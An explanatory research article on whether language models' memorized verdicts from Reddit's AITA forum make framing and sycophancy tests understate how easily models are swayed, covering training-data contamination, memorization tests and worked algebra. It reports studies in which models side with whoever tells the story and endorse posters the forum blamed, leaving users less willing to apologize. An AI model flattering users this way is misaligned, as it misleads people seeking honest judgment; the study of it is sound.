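# Memorized verdicts and the measurement of framing effects in language models' judgments of Reddit moral dilemmas

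## Reddit moral dilemmas as tests, and the claim about memory

r/AmItheAsshole, usually shortened to AITA, is a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The photographer Marc Beaulac started it in 2013, and by August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. Researchers use its posts to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a post, ask who was at fault, and compare the answer with the forum's. Some go further and retell the story from the other side, or in kinder words, to find out whether the model's verdict moves with the telling.

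These tests may overstate how hard a model is to sway. Many of the posts have been public for years, and developers have probably trained their models on a good number of them, verdicts included. If a model has memorized the forum's verdict on a post, it may give the same answer to retold versions from memory rather than judgment.

### How a post gets its verdict

The author of a post is its narrator. The title has to begin with "AITA" or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole", for things the narrator has not done yet). Readers answer in comments, and most attach one of five labels:

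- YTA, "you're the asshole": the narrator is at fault.
- NTA, "not the asshole": the other party is at fault.
- ESH, "everyone sucks here": both are.
- NAH, "no assholes here": neither is.
- INFO: the post leaves out too much to judge.

Readers also vote comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot tags the post with the label from the top-scoring comment (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*). Only direct replies to the post count (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). The crowd verdict is therefore the label on one popular comment, not a poll of commenters, and a post tagged YTA can have many NTA comments.

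The verdicts are also skewed toward NTA. In the posts that Nguyen and colleagues collected, NTA made up 65% of verdicts in 2018 and 55% in 2019. A model that always answered NTA would agree with the forum more than half the time, so raw agreement is weak evidence about how a model reaches its verdicts.

### Why researchers like the data

Much of the earlier research on moral judgment used stark, unfamiliar cases, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Nguyen and colleagues point out that few people ever face such a choice, but nearly everyone has to deal with difficult in-laws at a wedding. AITA is full of everyday conflicts like this. Nautilus reported that in an analysis of 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021, family was the most common concern (21%), ahead of the workplace (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%).

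The posts also come with a human verdict, so researchers don't have to collect one. They are one-sided because the narrator took part in the quarrel and chooses what to mention and how to put it, much as a person does when asking a chatbot for advice.

The human verdict is a reference point and hardly a correct answer. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) includes a post whose narrator refused to go into a store and buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The forum's verdict was YTA, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 agreed. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B blamed nobody, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the sister, and Gemma blamed both. Such disagreement makes it hard to score any single verdict as right or wrong. It is easier to test whether a model gives the same verdict when someone else describes the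 same events, as framing tests do.

### Seen posts and unseen posts

A language model learns from its training data, a huge body of text that includes much of the public web. The model's training cutoff is the date after which that data contains little or nothing. Seen posts are those from well before the cutoff, which are probably in the data. Unseen posts are those from after it, which probably are not. Whether a post is seen therefore depends on the model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because, to the best of their knowledge, the seven models they tested had not trained on them. The same posts are probably seen for a model released in 2026.

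Researchers call a test contaminated when its items appear in the training data. A model has memorized a text when training on it has left the model able to reproduce the text or something that went with it, such as its verdict. Contamination does not guarantee memorization, since models retain only part of what they train on.

A model recalls a verdict when it repeats one it stored in training, regardless of how the post is worded, and makes a fresh judgment when it works out a verdict from the text. Fresh judgments can still resemble the forum's, because a model trained on thousands of AITA threads may have learned the forum's general attitudes, such as those toward wedding guests who bring uninvited children, which carry over to new posts. The claim about memory concerns only the stored verdict on a particular conflict.

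*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) warns that models have trained extensively on Reddit, including AITA, so their evaluations may reflect memorized patterns rather than moral reasoning. To address this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a plain dilemma without the forum's jargon, then asked the same model three times whether the result looked like an AITA post. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This filter removes posts that still read like the forum, but it may not remove posts whose conflict a model has memorized, since a story can lose its Reddit style and still be recognizable.

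Most work on sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user at the expense of its own judgment) takes no such precaution. O'Brien released a public dataset of AITA posts in February 2020 (*AITA for making this?*), and researchers have used it since. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it in building a standard test for sycophancy, which includes 2,000 posts with the verdict YTA and 1,591 posts paired with a retelling from the other side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) reuses both sets. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) takes 200 posts from the same line of datasets, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gave posts from it to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. So researchers are testing 2026 models on conflicts, many of which have probably been online with their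 verdicts for more than six years.

### What counts as a framing effect

A framing effect is a change in verdict that occurs when a post is told differently but the events stay the same. To measure it, a researcher gives a model two versions of each post and calculates the flip rate, the share of posts on which the verdict differs. Some flips are due to chance, because models generate text partly at random and can give a different verdict when run again on identical text. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave unaltered posts to four models three times each, the verdicts varied between runs in 4 to 13% of cases. A flip rate has to exceed this noise floor before it is much evidence of a framing effect.

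Sycophancy can cause a framing effect, but so can other things. A retelling may put a different fact first, and a model may give that fact more weight no matter who is speaking. A response can also become warmer without changing its verdict. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments that blamed the poster to sound more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet common measures of "social" sycophancy, which count things like validation and positivity, scored them as more sycophantic. A gentle tone is therefore poor evidence that a model has yielded to the user, and the claim about memory depends on the verdict rather than the tone.

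### One conflict, three tellings

Take an invented case. A man posts this:

> AITA for selling my sister's bike? She left it in my garage when she moved away two years ago. I asked her twice to collect it and she didn't. Last month I sold it for $150 without telling her and spent the money on a lawnmower. She found out when she visited, and now she won't speak to me.

Suppose the forum settles on YTA, because he could have warned her and the money was hers. In a perspective flip, the sister tells the same story:

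> AITA for not speaking to my brother? When I moved away two years ago I left my bike in his garage. He asked me twice to collect it and I didn't. Last month he sold it for $150 without telling me and spent the money on a lawnmower. I found out when I visited.

A sympathetic rewording keeps the brother as narrator and keeps the events, but shows him in a better light:

> AITA for finally clearing some space in my own garage? For two years I made room for a bike my sister left behind when she moved away. I reminded her twice, and she never came for it. Last month I let it go for $150, which went toward a lawnmower. I hadn't told her, and when she visited and found out, she cut me off. It hurts to lose my sister over a bike.

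One very simple model has stored the forum's verdict and would blame the brother. Another would side with whoever is telling the story.

| Version | Model that recalls the verdict | Model that follows the teller |
|---|---|---|
| Brother's original post | YTA | NTA |
| Sister's retelling | NTA | NTA |
| Sympathetic rewording | YTA | NTA |

The labels refer to the narrator, so NTA in the sister's version still puts the blame on the brother. The model that recalls the verdict blames him all three times, while the model that sides with the narrator clears him when he tells the story and clears her when she describes the same dispute. The eleven real models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared both sides in 48% of conflicts on average.

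A model with no memory of the post could also answer YTA, NTA, YTA, by concluding from each version that a person should not sell a relative's property without asking. Its answers would match those of a model that recalls the verdict, so the answers alone can't distinguish the two. Only a conflict new to both models can. The first model would still judge by the details of the conflict, while the second would have no verdict to recall and might either judge well anyway or side with whoever tells the story.

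The table oversimplifies in two ways. The model that follows the teller gives NTA to both of the brother's versions, so a researcher who compared only those two would record it as perfectly consistent. A more realistic model would probably side with the teller less completely, blaming the brother in his plain account and excusing him in the sympathetic one. The table also assumes that a model with a memorized verdict remembers who did what, but it might have stored only the label YTA with the bike story. It would then give YTA to the sister as well, so recall would make it look less consistent about who was to blame.

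The claim is that, for posts a model saw in training, recalling the crowd's verdict tends to keep the model's answer the same when the story is told differently. Tests built on such posts would therefore understate how much framing sways the model.

### Why it matters, and where the claim stands

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe a recent one, which no forum has voted on and which isn't in any model's training data. If the claim is right, a model could pass a framing test on old posts and still tell each person in a new quarrel what they hope to hear.

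Almost a third of US teenagers report using AI for "serious conversations" instead of turning to other people, according to Stanford University (2026). Myra Cheng, who led the work on *ELEPHANT* with Sunny Yu, told Fortune (2026) that people around her were "sometimes being misled by how it tends to take your side, no matter what". In a related study, Cheng and others ran experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that those who received sycophantic answers were less likely to say they should apologize and more convinced that they were right.

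In the same study, the models endorsed the poster's actions in an average of 51% of cases where the forum had largely agreed that the poster was in the wrong. This counts against any strong version of the claim. Many of those posts were probably in the training data, and if the models had stored the verdicts and relied on them, they would have blamed the poster far more often. Either they had memorized few of the verdicts, or their tendency to side with the user outweighed what they had memorized. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, since the models might have endorsed the poster even more often in conflicts they had not seen in training.

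The claim about memory is a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence on it is mostly indirect. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare framing effects on seen and unseen AITA posts. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues retold posts that their models had most likely seen. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, a period they chose to reduce overlap with known training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 appear in both studies, but any gap between the results could come from differences in method rather than memory. *ELEPHANT* moved the story to the other party and allowed only YTA or NTA as answers, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the original narrator's side of the story and allowed all five labels.

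## What a model may have stored about a post, and how to tell

Suppose the brother's post about the bike were real and had been public for years. A model trained on it could hold four different things:

- the text of the post, so that the model can continue the story from its opening lines
- the verdict, as a loose sentence such as "YTA, it wasn't your bike", with no story attached
- the link between the two, so that this story brings up this verdict
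- general knowledge of the genre, for example that most posts end in NTA and that commenters dislike people who sell what isn't theirs

A model can recall a verdict only if it has stored the link between the post and that verdict. A model that can recite the post but never learned its verdict still has to judge it. A model that knows the genre will often guess the forum's verdict correctly, but it will do so on new posts as well as old ones. These cases are easy to confuse because the model seems to know the forum in each of them, and several of the usual tests for memory detect recitation of the text or knowledge of the genre instead of the link.

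### How story and verdict end up in one document

A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, largely within one document. It gets little or no training in predicting a verdict from a story unless the verdict follows the story in the same document. The chance that a model has stored the link between a story and its verdict therefore depends a good deal on how its developer divided Reddit into documents.

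A saved copy of the forum page keeps the title, tag, story and comments together, but developers who work from Reddit archives may separate them. *Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) describes an open training corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Reddit portion draws on 378 million submissions and comments, dated December 2005 to March 2023. The team tried three formats on models with about a billion parameters: every submission and comment as its own document, comments joined into dialogues with the submission left apart, and whole threads as single documents. The first format gave the best scores on standard tests. It would put the brother's story and the comment that blames him in separate documents.

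Dolma also excludes comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes. A short verdict such as "YTA. Not your bike, not your money" would be removed. A long comment could remain, and long comments often restate the facts ("you kept it for two years and never once said you'd sell it"), which might link the verdict to the gist of the conflict even without the original post. That link is weaker than one learned from seeing the post and verdict together.

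The bot's tag is a field attached to the post, so it appears in the text only if the developer copies it there. But narrators sometimes write the verdict into the story. O'Brien's cleanup of the 2020 dataset included removing edits along the lines of "you're right, I was the asshole". The word "edit" was among the five most informative about a post's verdict, and O'Brien joked that people who lose go back to edit their posts. Such an edit puts the story and verdict in one document however a developer splits the threads. If a test post still contains the edit, the model can also get the verdict from the post without having memorized it.

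Meta's OPT, an older open model, was trained on only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, according to Soldaini and colleagues. That chain may well be a side argument that never includes the winning verdict. Almost no information is available about the training data of commercial models. The same survey found next to nothing about Claude's data, and little about GPT-4's beyond a rough date range and the fact that it came from a mix of internet and third-party sources.

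Reddit text can also reappear later in training in a rewritten form. *Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025) lists 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, called "Reddit To Flashcards", among the 100 billion tokens of a late training stage. If AITA threads went into this dataset, a flashcard could pair a conflict with its verdict even if an earlier stage had kept them separate.

Public datasets are the most direct way for a model to have learned a post's verdict, because they are made to pair the text with the label. O'Brien's dataset puts each post's title, text and verdict in one row, and has about 111,000 posts before cleaning and 63,000 after. *AITA-Reddit-Dataset*, by OsamaBsher and Sabri, has 270,709 entries up to April 2023, each with the title, the text, the verdict and two top comments that agree with it. The Hugging Face user MattBoraske offers another 29,339 training examples,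 with verdict classes taken from the top comments. An old post could be in all three datasets and in the forum's own pages.

An AITA dataset could get into training data through a public code repository. When Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma for well-known test sets, they found six with every item present, and they traced many of the test sets they found to copies in such repositories. O'Brien's table is less likely to get in this way because it sits in a storage bucket outside the project's code repository, and the Dolma team filtered spreadsheet-like files out of the code it collected.

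News sites and video channels also retell the most popular posts, often including the verdict in the same article or transcript. Developers remove exact duplicates before training, but this doesn't remove the same story told in new words. A famous post may therefore appear in the training data dozens of times in different versions, and an ordinary one once or never.

### How many copies it takes

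*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful experiment on repetition. It trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. It randomly assigned each item a number of copies, from zero to 256. In ordinary training data, texts with many copies also differ from other texts in other ways (they may be simpler or more famous), and random assignment removes those differences.

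Models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three of the inserted test sets after a single exposure to each question. In models trained on 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a weaker effect on nearly every task. Models with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a question than models with 1 billion. In a set of smaller runs, the finished model had not retained items that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It retained items from the last quarter better than items spread over the whole run.

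These numbers are hard to apply to a 2026 chatbot. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens according to Wei and colleagues, thirty times their own largest corpus, so a post that appears once is far more diluted. But the models are also much larger, and nobody has measured how the two effects balance at that scale. A reasonable guess is that models retain little of an ordinary AITA post with one or two copies, but may recall a much-copied post that keeps turning up in new datasets and articles. If so, for most of the forum, a post's presence in the training data is poor evidence that a model memorized it.

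Each biography in the experiment described an invented person, listing facts such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always supply a missing fact when given most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the name. It also retained some kinds of fact better than others from the same biography. A model could therefore have stored the brother's story well without retaining the verdict, or have stored the verdict but need more than the post's title to produce it.

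Memorizing answers could also lower accuracy when a question changed. WinoGrande, one of the inserted tests, has sentences with a blank that the model must fill with one of two candidates. In an invented example, "Ann gave Beth a coat because ___ was cold," the right answer is Beth, but changing "cold" to "generous" makes it Ann. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on one sentence of such a pair did worse on the other than on sentences whose counterparts they had not trained on, probably because they reused the stored answer where it was wrong. When models trained on a multiple-choice question and were tested on a fill-in-the-blank version, accuracy could fall as the number of training copies rose.

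Training on paraphrases gave mixed results. A model trained on many paraphrases of a biography could still answer questions about the person, and at high repetition it did better from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies. This suggests that a model could remember a famous AITA post better from retellings than from reposts of the same text. But a model trained on paraphrases of an exam question couldn't answer the original. A moral dilemma with a verdict resembles both cases, since it contains facts about people and a question with a labelled answer, so the experiment doesn't settle which result would apply to AITA posts.

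### A stored verdict can go unused

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed that storing an answer is different from using it. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with many copies of a sentiment test, in which each sentence has one of five labels. They left some of the test sentences out. To measure memorization, they hid the labels and compared how often the model filled them in correctly for seen and unseen sentences. To measure use, they gave the model ordinary training on the task and compared its accuracy on the same two groups.

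With 200 copies and a small amount of Wikipedia, the memorization gap reached 60 percentage points and the gap in task accuracy almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia, the memorization gap was still 15 points, but the gap in task accuracy was under 1 point. The model had memorized a good number of the labels, but they barely improved its accuracy on the task.

These models are tiny by present standards, so the numbers won't transfer to current ones. The results on timing also differ from those of Wei and colleagues, since early exposure led to the most use in BERT but to forgetting in the newer models. This may not be a real conflict, because the two teams measured different things and used different training schedules. The distinction is still sound, though, and it fits chatbots well. Developers train a chatbot on web text, then train it further to behave as an assistant,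 and a researcher then asks it for its own opinion of a quarrel. A model could have the forum's verdict available, give it when asked what Reddit decided, and still tell the poster something kinder. This may be one reason for the earlier finding that models often endorsed posters whom the forum had blamed.

It also means that before attributing a steady verdict to memory, a researcher needs evidence both that the model has stored the link and that it uses the link when it judges. All the tests below address only the first requirement, at best.

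### Sorting posts into seen and unseen

The easiest method is to compare the post's date with the model's training cutoff. A date after the cutoff is fairly good evidence that the model hasn't stored the post. However, OpenAI reported trace amounts of data from after GPT-4's main cutoff, and a new post may retell a conflict that its narrator or somebody else posted before. A date before the cutoff is much weaker evidence that the model has stored the post, because the post may have been filtered out of the training data. The Dolma team, for instance, dropped submissions shorter than 400 characters and anything the poster had deleted or marked "over 18".

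Dates bring a second problem. One benchmark for detecting training data labelled Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen. Wei and colleagues recount that other researchers then found they could tell the two groups apart from clues to the period in the text, without relying on a model's memory. Old and new AITA posts also differ in their topics and in how often the forum's verdict is NTA, so any comparison of models with different cutoffs has to account for these differences.

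If the training corpus is public, a researcher can search it for the post. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared ways of doing this on 13 benchmarks and seven models. They judged each method by how well it flagged the items on which a model had an advantage. To test this, they compared the model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged items. Using the longest stretch of text shared with the corpus worked better than adding up all the shared fragments. Requiring matches longer than eight tokens missed real cases, as did ignoring stretches that occurred only once.

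The longest-match rule suits AITA because posts share many stock phrases. "AITA for not inviting my" will appear in the corpus whether or not the post does. To check for the link between story and verdict, the researcher must also see whether the verdict appears in the same document as the story. Singh and colleagues did the equivalent for multiple-choice tests by adding the correct answer to the question before searching. A search for exact wording will still miss news articles and other retellings, and researchers can't search the training data of most commercial models because it is secret. Open models' data can be searched, but indexing it takes considerable computing and storage. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed at least 60,000 hours of processor time to index the data of Olmo 3, and the index takes up 52 terabytes.

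Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a post and see whether it produces the rest. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has stored the text, but a failure is very weak evidence that it hasn't. Barmina and colleagues took documents that they knew were in the training data of three open models, gave each model the first 50 tokens, and sampled ten continuations per document. Only 0.14 to 0.52% of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. A researcher relying on this test would have wrongly classified nearly all of the training data as unseen. Even a success is evidence only about the post's text. The model might recite the brother's post word for word without having stored the forum's verdict.

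Likelihood scores measure how probable the model finds each token of a post, so the model doesn't have to recite it. The theory is that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Some versions use only the least probable tokens, where the difference should be largest. Wei and colleagues tested four versions on three kinds of inserted text, using their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the range of results. Each number is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen seen text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

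| Copies in training | Chance of ranking a seen text above an unseen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72–0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 256 | 0.95–1.00 |

The method is close to useless for a post with one copy in the training data and works very well for a post with 64, though a researcher could probably have found a post with that many copies by searching the web. Between these extremes, a researcher may mistake a familiar kind of story for a post that was in the data. A conventional story about a wedding guest list is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it, so it will look more familiar than a strange story that was in the data.

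Different tests can disagree widely about the same items. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. A web search for each question and its answer flagged 13.8% as contaminated. A fill-in test, in which six models had to restore a missing word or a missing wrong answer, flagged 72.5% on average. Some of the gap reflects contamination that the search missed, since a web search covers only part of what models train on. But the fill-in test also overstates contamination, because a capable model can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and Reddy and Karmakar compared its success with random guessing from the whole vocabulary. The same flaw would make a fill-in test on AITA posts unreliable, since a model can fill the blank after "my mother-in-"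 without having memorized the post.

### Asking for the verdict from the title

The most direct test of the link is to show the model only a post's title, such as "AITA for selling my sister's bike?", and ask what the forum decided. The title contains little to judge, so if the model gets the verdict right more often than the title alone allows, it must be using something from training.

It is hard to estimate how often a model could guess the verdict from the title alone. The base rate is too low an estimate, because titles hint at the verdict. "AITA for selling my sister's bike?" sounds worse than "AITA for asking my sister to collect her bike?" If 60% of the posts are NTA, a model that always answers NTA gets 60% right, and a model that knows the genre will do better without having stored a single post. O'Brien's simple classifier, which only counted the words in titles and bodies, got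 62% right when it sorted posts into two groups by whether the narrator was at fault, a result O'Brien called modestly above chance. A large language model should guess much better.

The better comparison is with the same model's accuracy on titles it can't have seen. Call that accuracy *g*. Suppose the model recalls the verdict for a share *r* of the seen posts, always correctly, and guesses on the rest as well as it does on unseen ones. Its accuracy *a* on seen posts is then

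*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, which gives *r* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

If the model gets 75% right on seen titles and 66% on unseen ones (invented figures), then *r* is 0.09 / 0.34, or about 26%. Using the 60% base rate for *g* instead would give 0.15 / 0.40, or about 38%, and the extra 12 points would be genre knowledge miscounted as memory.

The formula works only if the unseen titles are as easy to guess as the seen ones. The forum's habits change, as the falling NTA share showed, so the researcher should at least match the two groups by verdict and topic. Using equal numbers of NTA and YTA posts also helps, because a model that always answers NTA then scores 50%, no better than chance.

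A good result on this test still leaves some doubt about individual posts, since many have near-identical titles but different verdicts. A poor result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a title alone gives the model little to go on. The biographies showed how much worse a model can do with only a name than with the surrounding facts. The test could also include the opening of the story, stopping before the facts that decide who was wrong. For the bike, that might mean mentioning the two years in the garage but not the sale without warning. However, the more of the story the model gets, the more it can judge the case for itself instead of recalling the verdict. The unseen posts must also be shortened in the same way for the comparison to be fair.

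### Rewriting posts and asking where they came from

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues tried to remove the problem instead of measuring it, using the rewriting and filtering described earlier. Only 1,618 of their 22,451 posts (7.2%) passed the filter, meaning that GPT-4o-mini never flagged the rewrite as an AITA post. The model might seem to have memorized the other 93%.

The posts ran from July to December 2024, a period Russo and colleagues chose because it came after the cutoff of the GPT models they used. GPT-4o-mini could hardly have stored those conflicts or their verdicts, yet it flagged more than nine in ten of them at least once. It recognized the kind of story, with a family member, a grievance and a question about who was out of line. Any model trained on a lot of the forum can do that with a new post.

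The test may not even be good evidence that GPT-4o-mini recognizes the genre. The question named the forum, which encourages a yes, and the test as described has no comparison group. Without knowing how often the model also flags stories from an advice column or stories invented for the test, a researcher can't rule out that part of the 93% reflects a tendency to say yes.

One of the surviving dilemmas shows how a memorized post could pass the filter. In it, a 16-year-old cashier's older sister, who is also her supervisor, writes her up over receipts for senior-discount drinks and scolds her about $2 left in the till. The dilemma retains the sisters, the drinks and the $2, so if this had been an old and much-copied post, a model that had memorized it would have plenty of details to recognize it by. Only GPT-4o-mini did the checking, so its answers don't show what the Claude, Llama or Mistral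 models in the same study had stored.

The rewriting suited Russo and colleagues' purpose of comparing the spread of human and model opinions without the forum's style prompting the model to imitate it. The posts' later dates did more than the filter to guard against memorization. To test whether a model knows a particular post, a researcher would have to ask for a detail that the rewrite leaves out and that the model couldn't guess from similar posts, such as what the cashier did next or how much the brother got for the bike, and check whether the model does better on old posts than on new ones.

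## How recall changes a measured framing effect

A memorized verdict can hide a framing effect if the model still recalls it when given a rewritten version of the story. If the rewriting breaks the recall, the test goes wrong in other ways, some of which make the model look easier to sway than it is. The algebra below uses invented numbers to show how these errors could arise, and is not evidence that they do.

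Number the versions of a story 1, 2 and so on. When the model reads version *i*, it recalls the stored verdict with probability *m*ᵢ and otherwise judges afresh. Let *v* be 1 if the stored verdict blames the narrator and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q*ᵢ be the chance that a fresh judgment of that version blames the narrator. The model then blames the narrator with probability

*P*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ *v* + (1 − *m*ᵢ) *q*ᵢ

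A researcher can estimate *P* by asking the model many times. When a person brings a chatbot a new quarrel, *q* applies instead, because the model has no verdict to recall. The true framing effect is therefore the difference in *q* between framings, while the measured effect is the difference in *P*.

### The same narrator in a kinder light

Version 1 is the brother's original post about the bike, and version 2 is the sympathetic rewording. The chance of blame is *q*₁ = 0.6 for version 1 and *q*₂ = 0.4 for version 2, so the rewording lowers it by 0.2.

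Suppose the forum blamed the brother, and the model recalls that verdict half the time in either version. When it doesn't recall the verdict, it blames him with probability 0.6 in the original and 0.4 in the rewording. Overall, it blames him with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 in the original and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 in the rewording. The measured effect is 0.1, half the true one, as the claim about memory predicts. The measured effect would be the same if the forum had cleared him, since the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.2.

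Suppose the rewording changes the story so much that the model no longer recalls anything, so *m*₂ = 0. Blame in the rewording is then 0.4 whatever the forum decided, but recall still affects the original. If the forum blamed the brother, blame falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the measured effect is twice the true one. If the forum cleared him, blame rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because the model no longer recalls the verdict in his favour, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that kinder wording makes the model's judgments slightly harsher.

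| How often the model recalls the verdict | Measured effect, forum blamed narrator | Measured effect, forum cleared narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half the time in both versions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half the time in the original only | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Averaging over many posts can hide these differences. If 60% of the posts are NTA, the rest are YTA, and the model behaves as in the last row, the average effect is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.1, the same as in the middle row but for a completely different reason. A researcher would have to report results separately by crowd verdict to distinguish the two cases. Test sets with only one verdict can also distort the measured effect. The 2,000 posts in *ELEPHANT* that the forum judged YTA all belong in the first column of results, so rewording them in a way that broke recall would tend to exaggerate the effect.

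Recalling the forum's verdict distorts the measured framing effect most on posts where the model would otherwise have disagreed with the forum. For example, suppose the model mostly agrees with a YTA verdict and, without recall, blames the narrator with probability 0.9 in the original and 0.7 in the rewording. If it recalls the verdict in half the cases when it reads the original, the probability of blame there rises only to 0.95, and the measured effect is 0.25 instead of 0.2.

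The measured effect also depends on how a researcher collects verdicts. Some tests set the model to give only its most likely answer. In the first example, the probability of YTA without recall is 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for the rewording, so the model's verdict flips from YTA to NTA. With equal recall of a YTA verdict, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. The framing effect on the probabilities is halved, and the effect on the verdicts disappears because the model answers YTA both times.

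Recall also lowers the noise floor, the rate at which two judgments of the same post disagree. Without recall, two judgments of the original post disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). When the model recalls a YTA verdict, they disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A comparison of seen and unseen posts therefore needs a separate noise floor for each group.

### When the other party tells the story

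The labels refer to the narrator, so how recall affects a perspective flip depends on whether the model memorized which party was at fault ("the brother was wrong to sell the bike") or only the story's label.

| Forum's verdict on the brother's post | What the model stored | Brother tells it | Sister tells it | What a researcher would think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | The party | YTA | NTA | Consistent |
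| YTA | The label | YTA | YTA | Blames whoever is speaking |
| NTA | The party | NTA | YTA | Consistent |
| NTA | The label | NTA | NTA | Sides with whoever is speaking |

A model that remembers which party was judged at fault will blame that party whoever tells the story, so the test won't detect sycophancy even if the model would strongly favor the narrator in a new dispute. If the model instead remembers only the label NTA ("not the asshole"), it will clear whichever party tells the story and look sycophantic, even if it judges new disputes fairly.

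The measured effect can depend heavily on what the model stored. Suppose that a model clears both tellers in 50% of conflicts when it judges afresh, and that it recalls something in both versions of 40% of conflicts. If it stored which party was at fault, it will clear both tellers in only 30% of conflicts. If it stored the label and every post in the test was NTA, it will clear both in 70%. If half the posts were NTA and half YTA, a model that stored labels will clear both in 50%, the same rate as without recall. The only sign of recall would then be an unusual number of conflicts in which the model blamed both tellers, which a model that flatters tellers would seldom do.

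Recall can hide sycophancy even when the model fails completely to recall the verdict on the retelling. Suppose a model always sides with the speaker when it judges afresh, but remembers that the forum judged a brother's post YTA. It blames him from memory, then clears his sister when she retells the story, because she is the speaker. Together the answers look like a settled view that he was wrong. If the forum had judged the post NTA, the model would clear him from memory and her because she is the speaker, and the two answers would show the full extent of its sycophancy.

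In a third-person retelling, a label that begins with "you're" doesn't clearly refer to anyone, because neither party is the speaker. The researcher also has to keep track of whose fault the label records. Isley and colleagues told the model that scored the answers to always treat the original asker as the focal person, even in third-person rewrites where that person becomes "Person A", and regardless of whom the answer criticized. Without a rule like this, the scoring could make a stable opinion about the brother look like a flip.

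Whether models store the party or the label probably depends on which documents they learned from. A comment such as "you sold something that wasn't yours" connects the blame to an act, and a news article reporting that Reddit sided with the sister names the party. A row in a public dataset pairs the story with a bare label, so these datasets are the most likely source of label-only storage. No published experiment appears to have tested this on AITA posts.

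The nearest evidence comes from mathematics. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed existing problems so that the old answer became part of the question. In an invented example, "Tom buys 4 pens at $3 each. How much does he spend?" becomes "Tom spends $12 on pens at $3 each. How many does he buy?" A model that answers 12 behaves like one that repeats a memorized verdict after the roles in a dilemma have been switched. Across 20 open models, this happened in 1.1 to 2.9% of cases on problem sets from 2024 or earlier, and less often on newer ones. These rates may overestimate recall, because the old answer appears in the new problem and a confused model can copy it. A cruder version that also kept the original question in the text raised the rate to 5.7% on one set, but there a model may have answered that question instead of the new one.

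So models seem to rarely simply repeat a stored answer in maths once the problem has changed this much. They could do so more often with moral verdicts, since a model can check a number against the problem but has no comparable way to check a verdict like YTA.

### Does recall survive a rewrite?

Everything above depends on how far *m* falls when someone rewrites the story. Researchers who test for memorization make opposite assumptions about this.

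Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied three models that could often solve school maths problems without writing out any reasoning. To test whether the models had memorized the answers, the researchers took the problems each model had solved this way, in 11 languages, and changed a single number to make the old answer wrong. A model that still gave the old answer had probably recalled it. The test therefore assumes that recall survives a small edit, even one that changes the meaning. In English, the models gave the old answer for 27 to 32% of the problems. When they could reason in writing first, the share fell to 16 to 25%. These figures are upper limits on recall, because around 10% of the edits had failed to change the answer and the models had ten attempts at each problem.

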